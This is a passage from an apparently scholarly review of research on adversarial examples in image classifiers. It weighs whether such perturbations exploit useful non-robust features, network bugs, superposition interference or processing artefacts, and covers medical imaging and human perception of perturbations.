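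*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer et al., 2019) reports that two outside researchers, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, reproduced the result with their own code, although both had been sceptical. Nakkiran found that it held for ℓ∞ as well as ℓ2 budgets and was not sensitive to the details of the set-up. The MIT group also tested their classifiers on CIFAR-10.1, a test set other researchers collected later. The classifier trained on random targets scored 55% and the one trained on fixed targets scored 44%.

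The experiment also helps explain why attacks transfer between models. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the fixed-target pictures. The types that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by attacks made for the original ResNet-50. Models could be fooled by the same attack because they share a flaw or because they have learned something real, and this correlation favours the second explanation. That explanation does not cover every attack, since Nakkiran also constructed perturbations that do not transfer and from which a new model learns nothing.

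The experiment suggests that the panda's perturbation contains useful signal, but doesn't settle the question. The experiment's perturbations were made in 100 small steps toward a target class, whereas the panda's was made in a single step away from "panda". The result also concerns tens of thousands of perturbations together, so many of them could contain no useful signal.

### Why fixed targets are the harder test

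Before the attack, a picture's visible content is unrelated to its randomly chosen target label. A frog is as likely to be labelled "ship" as "horse". The attack can create a slight correlation, because the optimiser uses whatever raises the target's score, and that may include a faint trace of a robust feature.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much a classifier could learn from such traces. Goh took ten features from a robust linear model of CIFAR-10 and trained a linear classifier on the relabelled pictures using only those features. They were linear so that their robustness could be proved. With random targets, the classifier scored 23.5% on the ordinary test set, so some robust signal had leaked into the perturbations. The total for comparison is 63.3%, the CIFAR-10 result. Goh instead uses 88%, the restricted ImageNet result, which makes the leak look less serious.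 The 23.5% figure is also only a lower bound, because a deep network might extract more.

In an appendix to the original paper, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with a robust model in place of the ordinary one, and the result fits Goh's finding. Attacks on a robust model should draw mainly on robust features, yet a new classifier trained on the attacked images, with randomly chosen target classes, scored 25.2%.

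The MIT group replied that they had designed the fixed-target version partly to deal with this problem. Suppose a feature equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can change it by at most 0.1. If the labels are random, the feature's average agreement with them starts at 0, and the attack can raise it to 0.1, which a classifier could learn from. If every cat is instead labeled "dog" and every dog "cat", the agreement starts at −1 and the attack can raise it only to −0.9, so the visible feature still points strongly to the wrong answer.

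With fixed targets, a classifier that learned what the pictures visibly show would fail the test. It would learn to label frogs "horse" and would get every ordinary frog wrong. To succeed on ordinary photographs, a classifier has to learn the faint patterns even though the misleading visible content predicts the training labels very well.

The fixed-target classifier's 43.7% is therefore better evidence than the 63.3%, though it is lower. When Ilyas and colleagues scored the same classifier against the shifted labels, counting "horse" as correct for a frog, it got only 16.2%. They then made the fixed-target pictures by attacking a robust model, which left few non-robust features to learn from. A classifier trained on these pictures scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. Networks of this type can evidently learn the visible rule when the faint patterns do not compete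 with it.

Goh's ten robust features scored 6.81% on the fixed-target pictures, which is worse than guessing. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy on those pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) likewise describes the robust features in the fixed-target set as directly opposed to the original task.

Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019) points out a different problem in the definitions. Mixing a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one can produce a feature that meets the definition of useful and non-robust, even though all its information about the label comes from the robust part. Suppose the robust feature has a correlation of 0.9 with the label and the fragile one has none, but an attacker can shift the fragile one by 2. If the two are uncorrelated, their sum divided by √2 has a correlation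 of 0.64 with the label, which an attack on the fragile part alone turns into −0.78.

The MIT group accepted that their definition allows this but replied that the fixed-target experiment rules it out. An attack would flip only the useless part, so a new classifier would learn to connect the robust part with the wrong label and fail on ordinary photographs. This seems a good answer for the experiment, but the field still lacks a definition that separates the two cases. Goh's other construction, which adds up many fragile features that are each nearly useless, works like the average of 10,000 pixels and is closer to what the MIT group had in mind.

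### Copying one model into another

Eric Wallace of the Allen Institute for AI offered another explanation in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019). He argued that the MIT experiment was a special case of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another from its answers. In his view, the second classifier had learned about the first classifier and not about the photographs.

Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, so that it made many mistakes. Wallace then kept the 18,768 training pictures it got wrong, unaltered, and labeled each with the network's wrong answer. A new network trained only on these mislabeled pictures scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set.

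In another of Wallace's experiments, a network that could read handwritten digits assigned a digit to each picture in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing photographs, so a dress might be labeled "8". A new network trained only on these labeled pictures then read real handwritten digits with 91.04% accuracy. Adjusting the brightness and contrast of the clothing pictures to match those of the digits raised the accuracy to 94.5%.

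Wallace's results show that wrong labels can contain a lot of information when a trained model supplies them. But in the MIT experiment, the labels came from a random choice or a fixed rule, not from the first classifier. Anything the second classifier learned from the first must have come through the changes to the pixels, and that was enough for it to label new photographs correctly.

The MIT group gave a similar reply. They note that the experiment works when the two classifiers have different architectures, so the second can't just be recovering the first one's weights. They agree that distillation happens if the word means passing on features, but add that the second classifier could only be accurate on new photographs if those features were good ones. They suggest that Wallace's network had learned something like "green background means frog", a rule that is often right and that a second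 network could learn from the first one's mistakes. They also cite Nakkiran's perturbations, which change the first model's answers just as reliably but don't let a second model recover its behaviour.

One of Wallace's examples does show distillation without any real features. Wallace scattered 32 points at random over a square, gave them random labels and trained a small network to memorise them. A second network, trained only on adversarial versions of the points with the wrong labels, got 23 of the original 32 right. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so the second network must have recovered part of what the first had memorised. But Wallace tested it on the same 32 points, whereas the MIT group tested their classifiers on new photographs. On new points with new random labels, neither of Wallace's networks would be expected to do better than chance.

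### Rebuilding the training pictures from a robust model

If non-robust features cause much of the vulnerability, removing them from the training set should produce a more robust classifier without adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by building a "robustified" version of CIFAR-10.

They used a robust model's last internal layer before the answer, which holds the features it classifies with. To rebuild a picture of a frog, for example, they started from an unrelated training picture and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until this layer's output nearly matched its output for the frog picture. They kept the label "frog" for the result. Features that the robust model doesn't use should stay roughly as they were in the starting picture, where they have nothing to do with frogs. As a control, they rebuilt the collection the same way from a standard model. The figures below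 are accuracies on the original CIFAR-10 test pictures, with attack budgets measured in ℓ2 distance.

| Training pictures | Training method | No attack | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from a robust model | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from a standard model | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

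Changing only the training pictures raised accuracy under the smaller attack from 4.49% to 48.20%. Adversarial training achieves much higher accuracy, but this gain is strong evidence that the vulnerability depends on the data and not only on the training method. The control used pictures rebuilt from a standard model. These tend to look like the unrelated pictures they started from, so most of their labels look wrong to people, but a classifier trained on them still reached 87.68% accuracy on ordinary photographs.

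Later researchers have disagreed about how robust these classifiers are. The MIT group used attacks of up to 2,500 steps and found that accuracy levelled off at about 48%. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found only limited robustness when they used AutoAttack, a stronger standard set of attacks, with an ℓ∞ budget. The different norm may explain part of the gap. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* again found that ordinary training on a robustified set gives a classifier some real robustness.

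### How something like static can contain the signal

It may seem odd that a pattern resembling static could teach a classifier what a horse looks like. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, give a mathematical account for a simple kind of network. They consider two categories and a very wide network with two layers, whose weights hardly change during training. In the simplest case, a one-step perturbation r of an image x points along the line

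Σₖ yₖ · Φ(x, xₖ) · xₖ

plus a remainder that matters less as the images get larger and the training longer. The sum runs over all the training images xₖ with their labels yₖ, and Φ is a positive weight that depends on how far x and xₖ activate the same parts of the network. A single perturbation is therefore roughly a weighted sum of the whole training set, with one category added and the other subtracted.

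The task with 10,000 pixels shows why such a sum would be informative. Suppose there are 10,000 training images with equal weights. Multiplying each image by its label and averaging gives about 0.03 in every pixel, with an error of about 0.01, because the random variation cancels out and the faint pattern remains. Adding up thousands of real photographs would blur any recognisable shape but could still preserve the small average differences between the categories.

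Kumano and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a second network trained on the perturbations alone gives the same answers as the first. The conditions hold mainly for images far from the boundary between the categories. Practical networks are deeper and their weights change a great deal in training, so the theorem doesn't directly explain the CIFAR-10 results. It does show that a perturbation can look like static and still contain information about the categories, without any unusual mechanism.

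### Useful for labels and little else

Li and colleagues accept that non-robust features help to predict labels but deny that this makes them "real". They argue that a feature which captures something important about an image should also help models trained without labels. They tested three methods for training such models. One learns to match altered copies of the same picture, another to fill in hidden patches and the third to remove added noise. They trained each method on pictures containing only robust or only non-robust features, then fitted a simple classifier to its internal representation. They report the classifier's accuracy as a fraction of what the same method achieves with natural pictures.

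On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, ordinary training with labels reached 88.0% of its normal accuracy with robust features and 64.5% with non-robust ones. The method that matches altered copies reached 77.5% and 7.4%, and the method that removes noise reached 86.1% and 14.1%. Li and colleagues also found that attacks made for one training method rarely fooled models trained by another. They call non-robust features shortcuts that work within one training method.

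These numbers seriously limit what the MIT result means, but they don't refute it. Training a model to fill in hidden patches does little to make it keep a faint pattern that is mainly useful for predicting labels it never receives. The pattern is still in the photographs, and it still predicts the labels of new ones. But Li and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a feature that is "useful" in the technical sense is important to understanding the picture.

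### Medical images

A medical label usually refers to something that exists whether or not anyone can see it. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment with five collections from MedMNIST, a set of small medical images, covering tissue slides, chest X-rays, eye scans, abdominal CT slices and breast ultrasound.

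The researchers trained a network on each collection, took the training pictures that it classified correctly and perturbed each one towards a random target, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They then trained a new network on the perturbed pictures, relabelled with their targets, and tested it on unperturbed ones. They scored it by balanced accuracy, which gives every category equal weight. The new network reached 59.24% on the tissue slides, compared with 11% for guessing, and 81.62% on the chest X-rays, compared with 50%. It also scored well above chance on the other three collections.

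They also trained robust models, and tested every model on pictures with artificial damage such as blur, noise, altered contrast and JPEG compression.

| Collection and model | Undamaged pictures | Damaged pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, standard model | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| Tissue slides, robust model | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| Eye scans, standard model | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| Eye scans, robust model | 72.60% | 60.90% |

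Across the five collections, the robust models scored 2 to 12 percentage points lower than the standard models on undamaged pictures. They scored 8 to 33 points higher on damaged pictures, except on the chest X-rays. Under adversarial attack, the standard models scored almost zero, while the robust ones kept between 57% and 74%. The general pattern was the same when the researchers doubled the budget.

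The evidence that the signal is non-robust is weaker here than for CIFAR-10. Mouton and colleagues used only random targets, so some of the 59.24% may come from traces of robust features, which is the leakage Goh worried about. A fixed-target version would have settled this. The gap between standard and robust models is also an imperfect measure of what non-robust features contribute, because adversarial training changes more than which features a model uses. The images were also only 32 pixels wide, far smaller than those a radiologist works with.

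Mouton and colleagues describe non-robust features as uninterpretable to people and expect the relabelled pictures to look mislabelled to a specialist. Both claims are plausible, but no clinicians took part, so the study did not test what doctors can see.

### What a doctor could do with invisible evidence

Suppose a model reports pneumonia on a chest X-ray that looks clear to the doctor. People's judgement of the picture supplied the correct answer for the panda, but here the correct answer depends on whether the patient has pneumonia, which further tests may show. If the model has often been right about such cases, the doctor has a reason to order those tests even though nobody can point to a sign in the image. Doctors already rely on blood tests that measure things they can't see.

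A blood test, however, measures a known substance, and laboratories know much about what can disturb the result, whereas nobody knows what the model's faint pattern is. It might be a subtle change in the lung, or a trace of the scanner that a hospital uses for its sickest patients. Either would predict pneumonia in the hospital's own records and pass a test on held-out images from the same source. Mouton and colleagues used such held-out images and say that independently sourced data would be a valuable further test. Until someone runs that test, high accuracy is a reason to trust the model only on images made in much the same way as its training images.

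Which model is more accurate on average depends on how often the images are damaged. For tissue slides, the standard model is more accurate when fewer than about 37% of slides are damaged in the ways the study simulated. For eye scans, the break-even point is about 24%. These are rough estimates, since real changes of equipment differ from simulated damage. Few doctors would accept even the robust model's 45.78% accuracy on damaged slides. Still, the estimates support Mouton and colleagues' view that the right choice depends on where a hospital will use the model.

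Averages also hide individual errors. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that non-robust features can mislead standard models even on unaltered natural images. A doctor has some chance of catching such an error, but only if they can see the sign the model relied on.

Asking the model for an explanation may not help. A common kind of explanation is a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the answer. In Mouton and colleagues' example of a CT slice showing a right kidney, the robust model's map concentrates on the relevant anatomy, while the standard model's looks almost like noise. A designer could smooth the second map until it looked sensible, but Ilyas and colleagues warn that making explanations more natural to people can hide features the model uses. A doctor who saw a neat highlight over the lung might then believe the model had found something there, when its answer depended on a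 pattern spread across the whole image.

Mouton and colleagues expect non-robust features to make users trust a model less, but they are unsure whether doctors would give up accuracy for a model they could check. They propose asking clinicians in realistic settings. The answer may well differ between a screening programme, where a second test follows every positive result, and a decision to operate.

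## Perturbations that carry no signal, and those that are artefacts

The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues does not rule out perturbations that contain no useful signal. Some perturbations could exploit an error in one network, and others could exploit patterns that predict a category only because of how networks or cameras process images.

### Errors of a single network

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to make perturbations that contain no features of the target category. Ordinary attacks tend to add such features. For example, planes usually appear against a blue sky, so an attack that changes a model's label from "dog" to "plane" may well make the picture slightly bluer, and bluer pictures really are more likely to show planes.

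Nakkiran trained eleven ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. One of them, f, was the victim. The other ten, f₁ to f₁₀, had the same design and training pictures but started from different random weights. The attack then looked for a perturbed picture x′, within the budget, that minimises

L(f, x′, target) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

where L is the loss and y is the correct label. The first term rewards changes that move the victim towards "plane". The second penalises changes that move the other ten away from "dog". A bluer background would probably raise the "plane" score in all eleven networks, so it would lower the first term and raise the second. The search therefore favours changes that affect the victim alone.

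Nakkiran tested the perturbations on a newly trained network, then repeated the fixed-target version of the relabelling experiment, in which every picture gets the label of the next category in the list. The last two columns give the accuracy of a network trained only on those relabelled pictures.

| Attack | Fools the victim | Fools a new network | Relearning: true labels | Relearning: shifted labels |
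|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The ten helper networks resist these attacks by design. The finding is that a network not used in the search also resists them. In the relearning test, the new network learned what the pictures visibly show and failed on the true labels.

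A negative result on the fixed-target test doesn't rule out a weak signal in the perturbations, because the visible content predicts the shifted labels so well that a network might not learn that signal. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports results with random targets, where the visible content is little help. A network trained on Nakkiran-style perturbations scored 11.3% on ordinary photographs, compared with 10% for guessing and 62.0% for a network trained on ordinary attacks.

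These perturbations therefore cause errors that come from accidents in one network's weights. Other networks with the same design and training data give the right answer, and a new network trained on the patterns learns almost nothing about real photographs.

Nakkiran also built a task that suggests how such accidents arise. Every picture is nearly all black or nearly all white, with pixel values within 0.1 of −1 or +1, and one label in ten is wrong. A rule that checks whether the picture is lighter than mid-grey would withstand ℓ∞ attacks of up to 0.9. When a ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test picture. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. To fit the wrong labels, a network has to give different answers to almost identical pictures, and this leaves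 errors close to ordinary pictures.

The MIT group welcomed both results. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, they say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that fixing errors will not eliminate the ones that do. They also say that Nakkiran's perturbations fit their earlier finding that perturbations which transfer less between models also tend to be less useful for training a new model, since his do neither.

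### How common such errors are

An ordinary attacker has no reason to include Nakkiran's second term, so the construction doesn't reveal how often ordinary attacks exploit errors of this kind. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* estimates the share. The researchers trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and averaged their outputs. For each successful attack they computed

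score = D(original, perturbed) / D(typical pair)

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how far apart two sets of category probabilities are. The numerator is the distance between the four networks' average output before the attack and after it. The denominator is the average distance between the outputs for ordinary pictures of the two categories. If the outputs for frogs and horses are typically 0.8 apart, and the attack moves the output for a frog by 0.04, the score is 0.05. A score near 1 means that the attack changed the networks' output about as much as replacing the frog with a real horse would. A score near 0 means that the attack barely changed the networks' output, and the paper calls such a case an adversarial bug.

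The table shows what share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers scored below 0.10. The middle column is for sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

| ℓ∞ budget | Standard training | Sharpness-aware | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | not given |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | not given |
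| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not given | not given | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not given | not given | 3.5% |

Weak attacks on a standard model mostly exploit errors, while strong ones almost always affect the other networks too. The exact share depends on the cut-off. At 1/255, it is 23.1% with a cut-off of 0.01 instead of 0.10. The researchers think the two kinds probably lie on a continuum.

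The high percentages for adversarial training are shares of a small number of successful attacks. At 5/255, the attack lowered the adversarially trained model's accuracy by only 9 points, from 87.8% to 78.8%, so errors account for roughly 4 pictures in every 100. For the standard model at 1/255, a fifth of that budget, they account for about 18 in every 100.

The CIFAR-10 percentages do not apply to the panda, although its budget was also just under 1/255. The panda picture has 49 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR-10 picture, and an ℓ∞ attack gets stronger with every value it can change. The small budget alone therefore does not show that the perturbation exploited an error of GoogLeNet.

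The errors caused by Nakkiran-style attacks are also fragile. The researchers made ordinary and Nakkiran-style attacks with a budget of 16/255, then applied random flips, crops, slight rotations and colour changes like those used in training. Ordinary attacks kept their target label 95.1% of the time, compared with 3.9% for Nakkiran-style attacks. The network returned to the correct label in 85.7% of the Nakkiran-style cases.

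Sharpness-aware training reduces the share of errors but doesn't make the useful features harder to attack. The average ℓ2 perturbation needed to change those features was 0.38 with or without it, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. This is good evidence that the errors and the non-robust features are separate weaknesses.

The whole classification depends on the assumption that if a perturbation changes other networks' outputs, it must have changed something predictive in the data. But networks could also respond alike because they store information in the same awkward way.

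### Too many features for the space

For each image, a layer of a network produces a list of numbers. Researchers often treat a feature inside the network, such as "furry" or "has wheels", as a direction in the space of such lists. A layer with 20 numbers has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If it represents 100 features, some of their directions can't be at right angles, so raising one feature slightly changes the readings of others. These unwanted changes are called interference, and storing more features than the layer has numbers is called superposition. Superposition usually works because only a few features are present in any one image.

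An attacker can change many features slightly so that their interference with another feature adds up. When 100 features share 20 dimensions, the typical overlap between two of them is at least about 0.2, where 1 would mean the same direction. Suppose every overlap is 0.2 in size, and the attacker changes each of 99 features by 0.05, up or down according to the sign of its overlap with the hundredth. The reading for the hundredth feature then moves by 99 × 0.2 × 0.05, or about 1, as if that feature were fully present. If the signs were random, the shift would typically be 0.1. The perturbation would look like a jumble, since the 99 features have nothing in common except their overlap with the hundredth.

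Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that this mechanism is at least one cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one. They trained 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Making features rarer in the data led the networks to store more of them. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 in one version of the attack. Conversely, adversarial training made the networks store fewer features. In the one pair of networks they compared in detail, the standard network had about twice the average interference of the adversarially trained one.

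Their evidence from real classifiers is less direct, because nobody can count the features of a ResNet-18. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of learned features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of robust ResNet-18s more accurately than that of standard ones, as would be expected if the robust models had less superposition. Attacks also activated more features. At the last stage, an ordinary image activated 126 of the autoencoder's features on average, and an image perturbed in many small steps activated 351. But a one-step attack, the kind used on the panda, activated only 128.

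Gorton and Lewis could not think of another reason for the more accurate rebuilding, but the feature account seems to supply one. If adversarial training makes a network ignore non-robust features, there is less activity to rebuild, whether or not the features interfered. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also objects that the study relies on a stand-in measure with untested confounds.

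### What interference predicts that useful features do not

In the feature account, a perturbation works because it changes a feature that predicts the label in the data. If interference is the cause, two networks trained on the same data could differ greatly in vulnerability, depending on their capacity.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on an artificial task. Each input is a list of numbers that count as evidence for one class or another, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. The experimenters can therefore recompute the correct answer after any perturbation, which is impossible with photographs. The network multiplies the input by a matrix W to squeeze it into m hidden dimensions, then scores each class c with a vector w_c. To move an input from class j to class k,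 the best perturbation of a given ℓ2 size is

δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)

Attacks found by ordinary search matched this direction closely, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match), while random directions gave 0. The match is weaker evidence for superposition's role than it looks, because the formula gives the steepest direction for any linear network of this form, with or without superposition, and a good search should find it. The survey similarly says that the formula alone does not establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

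Removing the superposition is a better test. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts at each perturbation budget produced no adversarial examples. Any perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the correct answer. The task was the same, so here the vulnerability came from having fewer dimensions than classes.

Attacks transferred more often between networks that arranged their features similarly. When the inputs were independent, networks from different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. The figure rose to 33% when particular pairs of inputs tended to occur together, and to 98% when correlations ran through the whole data set and forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement. An attack can therefore fool almost every network of a certain type without exploiting anything that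 would mislead a network with more capacity. Under the classification in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, such an attack would probably count as using features of the data.

Interference also predicts how an attack changes the scores of other classes. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the output of a vision transformer, a common type of image classifier. An attack that turned "truck" into "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". When ten CIFAR-10 classes shared two dimensions, the overlaps between the class vectors predicted these changes well, with an average correlation of 0.89. The correlation fell to 0.16 with ten dimensions.

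The first figure supports the theory, but the second limits it just as much. Both are averages over successful attacks, so attacks still worked on a network whose class vectors hardly interfered. Features may have been in superposition in earlier layers, or the attacks may have used non-robust features or errors. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary, which is about as much as the evidence supports. They also suggest that the two accounts might fit together, because the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the others and brittle in one that does not.

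### Features under other kinds of training

Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that non-robust features performed poorly under other training methods, and this weakness appeared on CIFAR-10 as well as Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, robust features retained 79.1% of normal accuracy under the method where they performed worst, and non-robust features retained 30.7%.

The dependence on method also holds in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues took non-robust features from a network that had been trained, without labels, to match altered copies of the same picture. New networks trained on those features reached 60.0% accuracy when trained the same way and 18.7% when trained with labels. Li and colleagues compared such features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone plants in training pictures so that a network associates it with a label.

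The researchers concluded that the distinction between kinds of training isn't absolute. An attack on the matching objective lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, but a simpler version that just pushed the network's internal representation away from that of the original picture lowered it to 33.2%.

Networks trained on pictures rebuilt from a robust model showed limited robustness, and Li and colleagues inferred that robust features alone might not be enough. Later work has changed that interpretation. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* also found that such a network had only 2.0% accuracy under attack at a budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. But only 9.6% of the successful attacks scored below 0.10, so most were not errors peculiar to one network. The researchers then rebuilt the pictures again, using the network trained on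 the first rebuilt set, and the new pictures looked like those rebuilt from a standard model. They infer that non-robust features had returned. A robust feature can consist of many finer patterns, and ordinary training can rely on those instead of the whole.

This undermines the argument that robust features are insufficient, but not the finding that non-robust features do badly under other training methods. Interference could partly explain that finding if networks trained by different methods arrange their features differently.

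### Artefacts

Besides noise and real features, Buckner describes artefacts, which are systematic patterns that arise when an instrument or a method of processing interacts with the world. A lens flare in a photograph isn't noise, because a viewer can infer from it where the light source is and how strong it is. But nobody at the scene would have seen the flare, and its shape depends on the lens.

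The Doppler shift shows how an artefact can both inform and mislead. Suppose a train sounds its horn at 400 hertz as it passes a listener at 30 metres per second. If sound travels at 340 metres per second, the listener hears 400 × 340/310, or about 439 hertz, as the train approaches, and 400 × 340/370, or about 368 hertz, as it leaves. This drop of about three semitones reliably accompanies the passing train. A listener who knows what causes it can calculate the train's speed from the two pitches, but one who doesn't may conclude that the horn changed its note, although the driver heard 400 hertz throughout.

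Buckner's closest analogy to a neural network is the Gibbs overshoot. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. If the signal jumps from −1 to +1 and stays there for half a cycle, the sum rises past +1 before it settles. Adding more waves moves this peak closer to the jump without making it appreciably lower. The peak is about 1.18 with either 5 or 125 waves, but it comes one twentieth of a cycle after the jump with 5 waves and one five-hundredth of a cycle after it with 125. An engineer can therefore use the overshoot to locate the jump, but would get a figure 18% too high by taking its peak as the signal's maximum.

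Non-robust features might likewise predict labels reliably because all the photographs, or all the networks, went through similar processing. Held-out photographs would not reveal the problem, as with the trace of a hospital's scanner, so a predictive artefact can mislead researchers until somebody finds its origin. In a related case, networks that generate images used to leave faint checkerboards in them. Engineers traced these to an interaction between the data and the step size of one operation, then changed the operation.

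One of the two ways Buckner proposes to look for artefacts is triangulation, which means applying very different methods to the same data and trusting the patterns they all find. Comparing copies of one network trained from different random starts is a weak form of triangulation, because the copies share a design and would share its artefacts. The comparison by Li and colleagues is stronger, and the non-robust features did badly in it.

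The other way to identify an artefact is to intervene. Buckner used to get visual migraines when cycling through a particular German forest on sunny days, probably because of the flickering light. The migraines perfectly predicted that he was in that forest, but treating them would not have changed the forest. To test the faint pattern that predicts pneumonia on a hospital's X-rays, technicians could scan the same patients on a second machine. If the pattern disappeared while the patients were still ill, it would have come from the first scanner and not from their lungs.

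What counts as an artefact also depends on people's purposes. The director J. J. Abrams deliberately filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares, and Buckner argues that they are not artefacts there. People usually use an image classifier to name the thing in the picture. By that standard, interference would also be an artefact, with a proposed origin in the way a network compresses what it has learned. The table lists it separately because it leads to more specific predictions.

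| Candidate | Transfer to other models | Relearning from the perturbations | Test that helps to separate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal: a property of the thing shown that predicts its category | Yes, to models that use the same feature | Yes, and the new model also works on photographs from other sources | The pattern still predicts the category with new cameras, new sites and different kinds of training |
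| Bug: an error of one network | Almost none, even to copies with the same design and data | None | Retrain from a new random start, or crop and rotate the picture slightly: the correct answer usually returns |
| Interference: overlap between stored features | High where models arrange their features alike, low elsewhere | Gorton and Lewis expect it to work but did not test it | Give the network more dimensions and keep the data the same: vulnerability should fall |
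| Artefact: a product of the processing | Yes, among models that process images in the same way | Yes, as long as the processing stays the same | Change the camera or the type of network, or alter the suspected origin: the pattern should change or vanish |

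## What people perceive in perturbations made to fool machines

Only experiments on people can show whether they see a perturbation as a sign of the category, and "see" can mean several things. One person may notice that a picture looks altered but see nothing new in it. Another may notice nothing and still be slightly more likely to choose the machine's answer. A third may name a different category. Researchers measure these responses with different tasks, and the results differ greatly between tasks.

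### Noticing a change

Researchers test whether people notice perturbations by asking them which pictures look altered. In a survey reported in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people each judged ten bird photographs in five versions, one unaltered and four perturbed with budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels out of 255. People did poorly at 1 and 2 levels, but spotted most of the perturbed pictures at 4 and over 80% at 8. The paper concludes that perturbations of 8 levels, a common budget in research, may be too easy to notice to count as successful attacks.

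Whether people notice a perturbation depends on more than its budget. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared pairs of face photographs and picked out the perturbed one 88.3% of the time with a budget of 16 levels and 60.8% with a budget of 8. But in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people who sorted a mixed set of pictures into "perturbed" and "clean" flagged only 42% of the perturbed ones at 16 levels. The two studies used different attacks, and perturbations are probably easier to spot in a side-by-side comparison.

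The 2026 paper also compared four attacks at the same budget of 16. Ten people chose the 20 most altered-looking pictures out of 40. They chose 84% of one method's pictures and about 30% of another's. All 40 were perturbed, although the participants believed only half were, so the percentages show which attacks look more altered but not how often people would notice each one.

*SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing adversarial attacks with human participants, replaces the yes-or-no question with a five-point scale of how modified a picture looks. An experiment with handwritten digits shows that graded answers can reveal more. In *Human Decisions on Targeted and Non-Targeted Adversarial Samples*, Harding, Rajivan and colleagues had the same people name digits, judge whether two images showed the same digit, and rate the similarity of two images from 0 to 10. In the first experiment, a targeted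 attack had changed a limited set of pixels in each digit. People named 94.2% of the altered digits correctly, compared with 96.8% of the originals. The more an attack had changed a digit, the less similar people rated it to its original, with ratings about 1.8 points lower for the largest changes than for the smallest. The small drop in naming accuracy alone would hardly have shown that people noticed the changes.

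In the second experiment, which used the gradient-sign method, people's accuracy at naming the digits fell from 97.8% to 82.7%. That is a large drop, but the perturbations were very strong, changing each pixel by an average of nearly 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The accuracy figures count errors of every kind, so they do not show whether people made the same error as the network or just had trouble reading the digit.

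### A glimpse of 63 milliseconds

Testing whether a perturbation pushes people towards a particular wrong answer requires a task in which people sometimes make mistakes. Given plenty of time, people name familiar animals almost perfectly, so a weak influence would be hard to detect. Elsayed and colleagues therefore showed each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns, a standard way to limit further processing of the image. The 38 participants then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". Other sessions used spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage.

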